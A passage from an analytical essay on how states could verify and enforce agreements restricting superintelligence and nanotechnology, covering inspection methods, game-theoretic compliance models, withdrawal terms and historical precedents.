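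The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however fast or decisive the forbidden weapon. The watching state would see any cheating at once, and would be no worse off than without a deal. This result assumes that a state with enough access can be certain of detecting an attempt. If so, it seems to answer Drexler, who thought that great potency made a ban much harder to verify. The assumption is reasonable for missile factories, but enough access to detect a speck-sized replicator might mean inspectors in every laboratory and basement. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive for capabilities that, like everything Drexler worried about, are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods.

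Drexler thought that inspection this intrusive would require rivals to be as open with each other as cooperation would, so they might as well cooperate. Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest instead that rivals will usually refuse both, because both would expose the same secrets. But inspection has to be this intrusive only if inspectors can't check one fact without seeing everything.

### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

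In the early 1980s the United States proposed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that would allow inspections at any time and in any place. American policy makers later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 used a narrower method, in which inspectors installed a sensor at a missile plant to detect whether a missile coming out was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Americans knew some cheating would remain possible but thought the sensor would detect enough of it.

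Structured transparency refers to arrangements that reveal the fact an inspector needs while keeping other secrets hidden. For example, an airport sniffer dog can find explosives in a suitcase without revealing the rest of its contents.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, describe a version for AI. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from a file. The string reveals nothing about the file, but its owner cannot later substitute a different file without the mismatch showing. A check would go roughly as follows:

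1. As a data centre works, its chips or its network equipment produce commitments to the code, data and models in use.
2. The owner later sends the actual files to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and both guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, then run tests on them, including tests that the inspecting state keeps secret.
4. The inspecting state receives only the results.

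With such a system, a state could show, without handing over its models, that it had trained none above a certain size. Inspecting a declared site would then be much less intrusive than cooperation, contrary to what Drexler expected.

The remedy is only partial. Each side has to trust the equipment, but nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate devices built from older, simpler chips, which the two sides could manufacture together. The neutral data centre would also hold both sides' most valuable secrets in one building, so its security would have to be extremely good. Automated tests also require precise rules. Computers can check how many operations went into a model, but a rule about which research leads toward superintelligence may need human judgement, and people would then have to see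 more of the confidential work. The method also cannot reveal undeclared data centres.

States can also reduce the trade-off by choosing where to inspect. Coe and Vaynman describe the nuclear agreement with Iran as providing comprehensive monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. This left a gap, but it was at the stage where the work is small in scale and easy to disguise. Harack and colleagues similarly advise governments not to put AI data centres next to secret military equipment, so that inspectors can later visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.

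### Checks on data centres

By early 2025, AI developers were close to using hundreds of thousands of chips for a leading model. With servers and cooling, 100,000 of the H100 chips common at that time draw roughly 140 megawatts, so a data centre of that size needs heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment. Someone with satellite images can find such a building, but it is harder to find out what the chips are computing.

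Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features exist, but technical problems remain and states might have to replace insecure chips |
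| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared use | Could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much computing took place | Could fit existing chips, but needs trusted computers and better methods of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
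| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | In use already, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors could use the sensors to check how much computing a cluster's owner declares. If power readings indicated that the cluster performed 10²⁵ operations in a month, and the owner declared work that added up to 8 × 10²⁴, inspectors would ask about the undeclared fifth. They could also repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a trusted computer to check the results. But if the readings were accurate only to within 5 percent, about 5 × 10²³ operations could go undetected, which is fifty times the amount at which the draft agreement on superintelligence would begin monitoring. Partly for this reason,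 Baker and colleagues claim to cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

None of the technical layers is ready to support a treaty today. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing now but could after five years of serious effort. Separate devices might take only months to design and install, though the team lists unanswered questions about doing so on a large scale. Features built into the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to produce new chips and owners would have to replace their old ones. Both reports are cautiously optimistic, but they are not independent, since Miles Brundage worked on both and Scher contributed to the Oxford report. Baker and colleagues describe theirs as a working paper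 that has not yet been formally peer reviewed.

How much a state must verify depends on what it has agreed to. Harack and colleagues think that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, because members can see what a joint institution is doing. Agreements to share chips or knowledge are also feasible, provided the sender can tolerate some misuse. Verification of these forms of guidance is further along than verification of any rule on computing. But a rule that developers must test a model before releasing it requires nearly the same verification system as a rule that they must not train it, because in both cases inspectors have to know which models, data and code the chips used. A ban on all new training may even be a little easier to check, since inspectors would only have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of finished models. Under a guidance agreement, they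 would also have to establish that the permitted training followed the rules.

Finished models are hard to monitor under either kind of agreement. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Drexler's remark about intangible software was right about trained models, even though training them has become a very large operation.

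### Research and secret sites

Scher, who led the writing of the draft agreement on superintelligence, has since examined how anyone would verify its restrictions on research. He lists 28 mechanisms: eight for secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips, and three for keeping methods and capable models from spreading. Several, such as speeches by leaders, are supporting measures that cannot reveal violations by themselves.

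The most developed methods are the traditional ones of gathering intelligence, interviewing people and rewarding informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar programme for secret AI projects, with asylum for informants and their families. He would place auditors in the leading AI companies, as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He also wants AI systems to review the companies' code and report only what bears on compliance. The AI review needs more development, since outsiders would have to confirm that it took place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

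Known companies are easier to monitor, because inspectors know where they are and they mostly obey the law. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover them or accept the gap.

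Small-scale research is less useful to a cheat than these figures suggest, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important ideas depends on the scale of the training. A secret team would therefore eventually need a large cluster. If it used a monitored one, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. This check makes hidden research harder to exploit even when nobody finds the laboratory, but it fails against a state with a secret data centre large enough for both the experiments and the final training.

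At present a secret project also needs rare experts. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to leading AI research, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if some of them disappeared from public work. However, the Soviet programme suggests that even tens of thousands of participants may not be enough to expose a secret quickly. The need for experts may also not last, since companies are working to automate AI research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project will need chips but hardly any people, so there will be fewer potential defectors and few people to interview. The detection methods that rely on people, which are ready today, would then become the weakest.

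Replicators would be even harder to detect. Inspectors might detect an attempt to build the first assembler if it took a large and unusual laboratory, but nobody yet knows what equipment it would require. Once an assembler existed, a sample too small to see could start production anywhere.

### Shrinking projects

Data centres weaken Drexler's objection only while dangerous capabilities require large ones. As training methods improve, the number of chips needed for a given capability falls in proportion to the training compute. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a capability that initially needs N chips will need N/gᵗ after t years, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time. The table starts from a capability that needs 100,000 chips.

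| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 66,700 | 29,600 | 13,200 |
| Threefold | 33,300 | 3,700 | 410 |
| Sixfold | 16,700 | 460 | 13 |

The threefold rate is the 2024 estimate on which the draft agreement relies. The sixfold rate represents faster improvement in methods, perhaps because AI systems are doing the research. The slowest rate is a guess at the pace of improvement if states successfully restricted research. Scher expects that banning such research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative, and nobody knows how much progress would slow. The estimates may also exaggerate what a small team could do, because some past gains appear only in large training runs.

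At the threefold rate, the project falls below 1,000 chips, the smallest number that Baker and colleagues' six layers cover, after a little more than four years. At the sixfold rate this takes about two and a half years, half the time Harack and colleagues allow for building a system to verify data centre rules. At the 1.5-fold rate it takes more than eleven years. A site with 3,700 chips would draw around 5 megawatts, and one with 460 chips would draw less than 1 megawatt, as many ordinary factories do. Satellites would not help much in detecting either site.

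Agencies might still find a small site eventually in other ways. If they have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, the chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. Over two years, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Several weak sources can together reach such a detection rate. For example, six independent sources that each have a 2 percent chance per month of revealing the project have a combined monthly chance of about 11 percent.

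This arithmetic is optimistic because some projects are harder to find than others. Suppose half are careless, with a 19 percent monthly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 1 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent in the first month, but 48 percent of the projects remain hidden after a year, and nearly all of those are careful ones. Efficiency gains also make projects easier to hide by reducing the power, chips and people they need. If the monthly chance of discovery fell to 2 percent for every project, 78 percent would still be hidden after a year.

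## Why states join, comply or leave

No court or police force can stop a great power that is caught cheating on an arms control agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states rely on reciprocity instead. Each state complies because it expects the others to stop complying if it cheats. An agreement that lasts for this reason is called self-enforcing.

Game theorists usually explain self-enforcement with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states decide each year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R = 3. If both race, each gets P = 1. If only one races, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would have preferred 3.

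If the game continues, each state can hold back for as long as the other does and race forever after the first violation. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that the game will go on. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − w), while cheating is worth T now and P in every later year, or T + wP/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good if

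w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, which most governments would meet. If cheating goes unnoticed for k years, the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so a three-year delay raises the threshold for w to about 0.79. Even when the condition holds, the two states may end up racing, since neither gains by holding back alone. They need a way to stop at the same time, which a treaty can provide.

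### When there is no later round

The threat of future punishment means little to a state that expects to win outright. Suppose that a year of cheating has a probability q of producing a decisive breakthrough, after which the cheat gets T every year and nobody can punish it. The condition for compliance becomes

w(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs and q = 0.3, the government must give next year a weight of at least 0.71. If q is above 0.5, no weight is high enough. Drexler thought that a one-day lag could be fatal, which puts q close to 1.

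The other state then has to respond before the breakthrough. Suppose it detects the attempt in time with probability p and resumes the race, leaving the cheat with P instead of T. Complying is better if p is at least (T − R)/(T − P). This is the same fraction as before, but it is now the minimum chance of timely detection. With these payoffs, inspectors would have to catch half of all attempts in time.

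### Temptation and mistrust

All of this assumes that a state would rather win alone than share in mutual restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is not true of superintelligence. Like Americans who favour a race, they assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and put survival first. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might then attack the data centres while it still could. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

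Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. In their text, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone 0, though their printed table appears to swap these figures. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, so even poor verification might be enough to sustain it.

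The threshold is low only if a state expects to gain little by winning. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that is confident of controlling the system, or that wants dominance more than safety, would probably value victory this highly. Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell what a government believes about the danger. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational governments that recognised each other as rational might need little verification and hardly any enforcement. This seems too optimistic, because a single government that underestimates the danger could start a race.

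McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, expect states to cheat whenever their security or prosperity is threatened. They warn that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. They also think people have exaggerated the dangers of AI and that American leadership benefits other countries, so they value winning much more than mutual restraint. Much of the disagreement about whether states would keep a treaty therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

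### How a pause shortens the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long two rival powers could sustain a pause in AI development when each is tempted to cheat. The paper partly tests Plan A, a proposed five-year pause by the United States and China. It examines a secret breakout (a breakout is one party's dash to a restricted capability). The other party has to respond within the catch-up window, the time the cheat needs to reach the most advanced capability held by others.

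In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up window is

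ln(1 + u)/c,

where c is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the initial ratio of progress by copying to progress by research. In the full model the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

If both sides obey the pause, their models stay as they are, but Gan assumes that their stocks of chips keep growing, so that compute doubles every six months. Each doubling makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has as far to go as one that started on the first day, but its own research runs four times as fast. Because copying does not speed up in this way, the window shrinks by about half, from 12 months to 5.74, instead of by three quarters.

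Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. His illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1.0, so to deter a breakout, inspectors must have at least a 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, chance of catching it within the window. If they detect breakouts at an average rate of m per month, their chance of catching one within a window of v months is 1 − e^(−mv), so m must be at least 0.383/v. Monitoring costs each government 27m, and each gains only 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will pay for a rate above 0.0556 per month. Both conditions can be met only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, and the follower's window falls below that at month 18.9.

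| Months into the pause | Catch-up window, in months | Monthly detection rate needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (racing is worth 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth to either government. The lead in capability never changes in this example, so a visible lead is a poor guide to how long an agreement will last.

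This kind of deterrence also leaves a government badly exposed if its rival cheats anyway. Monitoring just strong enough to make cheating unattractive would miss 68 percent of attempted breakouts. Cutting that share to 10 percent on the first day of the pause would require a monthly detection rate of about 0.19, more than three times what either government would pay for. A government that doubted its rival's good sense would probably want that much protection and might refuse to join without it.

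Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and to strategic control. Several plausible changes shift the date substantially.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both governments would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The other side needs two months to restart after finding a violation | 10.9 |
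| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, and relies on its own research | Never sustainable |
| Both sides do the same amount of safety research during the pause, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

The result also depends on what makes a breakout decisive. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes its paused models. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes those models by month 18.9. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI better than top human experts first, in month 39.6. If only the first to reach that level gains a decisive advantage, this breakout fails. The follower's earlier lead endangers the agreement only if a temporary lead is useful in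 itself, for example because the follower could attack during it.

Great danger from AI gives states a reason to hold back, as Katzke and Futerman rightly argue, but it also makes them less willing to punish a state that doesn't. The payoffs in the main example assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both sides race, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

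Several terms could extend the pause. Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable to each side, so each will fund more monitoring and has less to gain by cheating. The parties could also require faster detection as the pause goes on or schedule an earlier restart. If the leader guarded its methods well enough to halve the rate of copying, the initial window would grow from 12 months to nearly 15. The most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips, since the window shrinks in Gan's analysis only because compute grows, but he treats that growth as given. Even with a fixed stock of chips, secret improvements in training methods could also shrink the window. And since Gan counts only the resources monitoring uses, not the military secrets it might expose, governments may refuse monitoring sooner than he calculates.

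### Leaving openly

Most treaties let a state leave openly. Finke reviewed the exit terms of major arms control and environmental agreements and found that most set out how a single member can withdraw, but none named specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Several arms treaties allow a member to withdraw after a period of notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and in practice the member decides for itself whether this has happened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty stopped it from building defences against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still do not accept that it has left.

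Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement that caps training compute. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to react if an outside state began building one. A short notice period makes joining less risky for a government that may change its mind, but it gives the others less time to prepare. An announced exit is much less dangerous than a secret breakout because everyone can resume work at once, but a state planning a decisive breakthrough has little reason to give notice.

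A fixed end date causes a different problem. In a repeated game, nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat in it. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Governments are rarely so consistent, but Finke expects AI developers to use the last part of a fixed pause to prepare for a sprint. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the parties would end a five-year pause with about a thousand times the compute they had at the start.

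Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, the pause would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years. This favours whichever government most wants to resume. An agreement that continued until everyone accepted the conditions would favour the most cautious government, and impatient members might cheat or withdraw.

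Reputation gives a state some reason to stay. A government that breaks one promise may find it harder to get trade, loans or allies later. Finke assumes that, without special technical controls, reputation would be the main reason great powers kept to an AI agreement. But a good reputation helps only a state that will still need others, and Finke is unsure whether a state with advanced AI would gain much from trading with states that lack it. Reputation therefore fails in the same case as the repeated game, when one side expects to win so completely that it will never need a partner.

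Finke describes, but does not rely on, proposals for members to jointly hold cryptographic keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt development by withholding its key. This form of enforcement would not depend on a future relationship. A government that detected a breakout on declared chips could stop it at once, instead of restarting its own programme and hoping to stay ahead. Keys would not stop development in a secret data centre, and a state that had decided to leave might find a way to remove the locks from chips on its own territory. Each member could also threaten to shut down the others' AI during an unrelated quarrel. Few governments would accept that risk if hospitals, banks and armies relied on the same chips.

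### The record of past arms control

Past agreements might show how often states keep their promises. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They rate about 30 as at least partly or temporarily successful, and argue that success depends on two conditions. States must want the limit, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. The limit must also be workable, which is easier when the rule is clear, members can see whether others comply, and few states have to agree.

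Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to its success. Governments broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War and on bombing undefended cities in the Second, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, has generally succeeded in limiting exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Fear of retaliation matters more. Germany killed many people with poison gas during the Second World War but never used it against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. Reciprocity may become harder to maintain as more powers become involved. Scharre and Lamberth say that the treaties on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe collapsed in a multipolar world.

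They found that complete bans on a weapon have mostly done better than rules that allow it in some circumstances, such as the old limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing, which broke down in war. This favours suppression, because guidance agreements depend on these more complicated rules. But such rules have worked in peacetime between two parties, as in the American and Soviet treaties on missiles. An agreement to guide AI would therefore have its best chance if made before a crisis and between very few states.

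The overall success rate of agreements is a poor guide to what would happen with a decisive technology, because states choose which agreements to sign. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. Suppose states sign 40 bans on weapons they hardly want and honor all of them, and sign five bans on valuable weapons and honor two. The overall success rate would be 93 percent (42 of 45), but the rate for valuable weapons would be only 40 percent. The overall rate would also exclude every valuable weapon that states refused to discuss.

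States may join a weapons ban because they have little use for the weapon, and leave when that changes. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many members thought they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, mines looked useful again to countries on Russia's border, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving. But states sometimes give up useful weapons too. Most have given up gas, even though it can slow an army just by forcing its soldiers to fight in masks. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them consider them too valuable to abandon.

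An agreement can also be rated successful despite serious violations. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful with some exceptions, one of which was the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Changing the payoffs

States can also make an agreement more attractive by adding rewards and penalties. In the repeated game, raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold for compliance from 0.5 to 0.25. If that value stays at 3 but the other members impose trade sanctions that reduce a cheating state's later payoff from 1 to 0, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

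Countries had economic reasons to join the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Substitutes made it cheaper to give these chemicals up, and some large manufacturers expected to profit from selling the replacements. Members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could lose both suppliers and customers. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer members covered developing countries' extra costs of switching. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually almost every country did.

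An agreement on a dangerous technology could offer similar incentives. States that gave up general superintelligence could keep specialised AI for medicine or engineering as a partial substitute, members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and a fund could share the benefits. But no country could use refrigerator chemicals to dominate the others, and violations did not have to be stopped within months. When scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, governments had time to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Trade measures and funds work well on states that care about ordinary losses, but they are much less likely to stop a state that expects to escape all later losses by dominating the others.

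Drexler has since argued that the technology itself could change the payoffs by making everyone much richer. In a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen to conflict if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. A later article with the same title explains the reasoning using two parties that value resources logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same.

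Suppose two parties now share a total of 1 equally. If the total grows to 1,000 and they still share it equally, each goes from 0.5 to 500 and gains ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units of value. A party that takes nine tenths instead gets 900, which adds only ln(900/500), or 0.59. This extra gain is the same whatever the total, but growth raises what a party risks by fighting for it. If a failed fight leaves a party with what it has today, fighting for nine tenths of the thousandfold total makes sense only when the risk of failure is below about 8 percent. If the total were to grow by only half, a party could accept a risk of up to 59 percent.

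The argument is much weaker when the parties fear for their survival. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* concedes that "radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". Even 1 percent of the enlarged total would make the losing side 20 times richer than it is now, but only if the winner let it keep that much. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as resources approach zero, so a state that fears losing everything may take almost any risk to avoid that. The article also grants that some people value having power over others, which growth cannot give everyone.

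Drexler's arithmetic favours guidance over suppression because a ban gives states a much larger reason to cheat. Under a ban, each state stays at 0.5, and one that breaks out and takes nine tenths of the enlarged total gains 7.5 units. Under a guidance agreement that shares the growth equally, the same breakout gains only 0.59 more than compliance would. Guidance has this advantage only if the parties can develop the technology safely and believe that the others will share it. It also brings every party closer to the decisive capability, so a state that cheated could reach it sooner and the others would have less time to respond.

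## Agreements on the order and pace of advances

A guidance agreement lets its members move closer to a dangerous capability, so it protects them only if a defence or safeguard arrives first.

Suppose engineers will be able to build a certain weapon in five years and a defence against it in nine. For four years, anyone who has the weapon can use it on people who have no defence. If an agreement delays the weapon by three years and extra money brings the defence forward by one, both arrive in year eight and the gap closes. In general, if the danger would arrive at time D and the protection at time P, a delay of d and an acceleration of a leave a gap of

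P − D − d − a.

Acceleration takes only money and talent, but delay requires the members to stop everyone from building the weapon for three years. Every agreement of this kind therefore contains a smaller ban, and Drexler's objections to bans apply to it too. Whether guidance is more practical than suppression depends largely on whether the smaller ban is easier to define and verify than a ban on the whole technology.

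### Bringing protection forward

Drexler's limited assemblers and sealed laboratories were both meant to make advances arrive in a safer order. The public would get useful products, and scientists could study dangerous devices and invent defences, before anyone outside the leading force had an unrestricted assembler. The design of a dangerous replicator might leak from a sealed laboratory, but outsiders could not build it without an unrestricted assembler. Both methods therefore relied on keeping these assemblers from everyone outside the leading force.

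In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea "differential technological development" in a paper on threats to human survival. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that make other technologies less hazardous. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for people who fund and regulate research. Their paper, *Differential Technology Development*, describes three sorts of technology worth speeding up. Some make a dangerous technology itself safer, as a filter does for a power station. Others protect against its harms without changing it, as a seat belt does in a car. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces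 coal.

Sandberg argues that the order in which technologies arrive is often a matter of chance. Long sea voyages did not have to come before vaccines, and the reverse order might have spared the Americas terrible epidemics. Deliberate effort can also change the order. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth. Early buyers therefore help cheap solar power arrive sooner.

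Speeding up protective technologies also requires much less agreement than holding back dangerous ones. Sandberg explains this with the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when a single actor can cause a global effect. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The same effect helps protective research. If ten funders each have only a 20 percent chance of seeing the value of a vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89 percent. Any state can speed up defences alone, so states need a treaty mainly to ban dangerous technologies.

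A rule that requires a safeguard may also produce one that is installed but gives no protection. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that required a code to fire them. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, lagged for years in installing them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. An inspector who checked only that each weapon had a lock would not have detected such a code.

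### When the same research serves both

The main difficulty with differential technology development is that protective and dangerous research are often the same research. If holding back the danger by d years also delays the protection by a share s of that time, the remaining gap is

P − D − (1 − s)d − a.

In the example above, the gap closes completely if s is zero. If half the delay carries over to the defence, the gap is a year and a half. If all of it does, the gap is still three years, and the ban only postpones the same dangerous period.

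Encryption is a favourable case. A large quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect secrets, but mathematicians can design codes to resist such a machine without having one. The American standards agency published its first standards for these codes in 2024, when no quantum computer could break the old ones. In this case s is close to zero, but it is much higher for research on dangerous viruses. Some virologists alter a virus to learn how it might become more contagious, partly to help others design vaccines, but in doing so they may create the virus they fear. Sandberg would put more effort into vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses, which depend less on such experiments.

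AI safety research can also advance the capabilities it is supposed to make safe. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgements, which they hoped would help people control advanced systems. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the race to build more capable models. The method also made models better behaved, so it is still hard to say whether it did more to speed up protection or danger.

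Officials who had to sort research in advance would make mistakes. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks risks are easier to predict when they follow from a defining feature of the technology, as with the energy of a nuclear explosion, or when the technology improves in small steps and spreads slowly. They are hardest to predict for general-purpose technologies, which include AI and assemblers.

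Drexler worried about both AI and nanotechnology, and the order in which they arrive also matters. Sandberg reports an argument that safe superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help defend against nanotechnology and most other global risks. On this view, a long delay to AI would also delay that defense. The argument is widely debated, according to Sandberg, and works only if the superintelligence is safe.

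### Giving up a field or part of it

In 2000, Bill Joy called for people to relinquish whole lines of dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these technologies were too powerful for anyone to build a defence in time, and that the defences might be as dangerous as the threat. If he was right, a selective delay that lasts until defences are ready would never end, so it would amount to relinquishment.

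The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures and wealth, would require something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and would leave the work to less responsible people working in secret. He accepted "fine-grained relinquishment", his term for giving up only specific dangerous things while the rest of the field continues. His main example was a machine that can copy itself in the natural environment.

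Kurzweil took that example from guidelines that the Foresight Institute began drafting in 1999. These would forbid replicators that can copy themselves in an uncontrolled environment and discourage designs that could evolve. They suggest making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or component, or on instructions broadcast from outside, so that an escaped replicator would stop. The guidelines, which developers would adopt voluntarily, address accidents well, since a careful company has no reason to build a replicator that can live in the wild. They do much less about abuse, which Drexler had come to regard as the larger danger, because a hostile state would ignore them.

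Kurzweil was encouraged by the example of computer viruses, which people have kept under control by openly developing defences as new viruses appeared. But computer viruses rarely kill anyone, so defenders have been able to fail many times and learn from it. Kurzweil and Joy disagreed mostly about whether defences could be developed in time, and neither had much evidence, because nobody had yet built the technology they would need to stop.

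### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists tried something close to selective delay in the 1970s. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, or DNA joined from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would combine DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses with DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect people. The moratorium had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists observed it.

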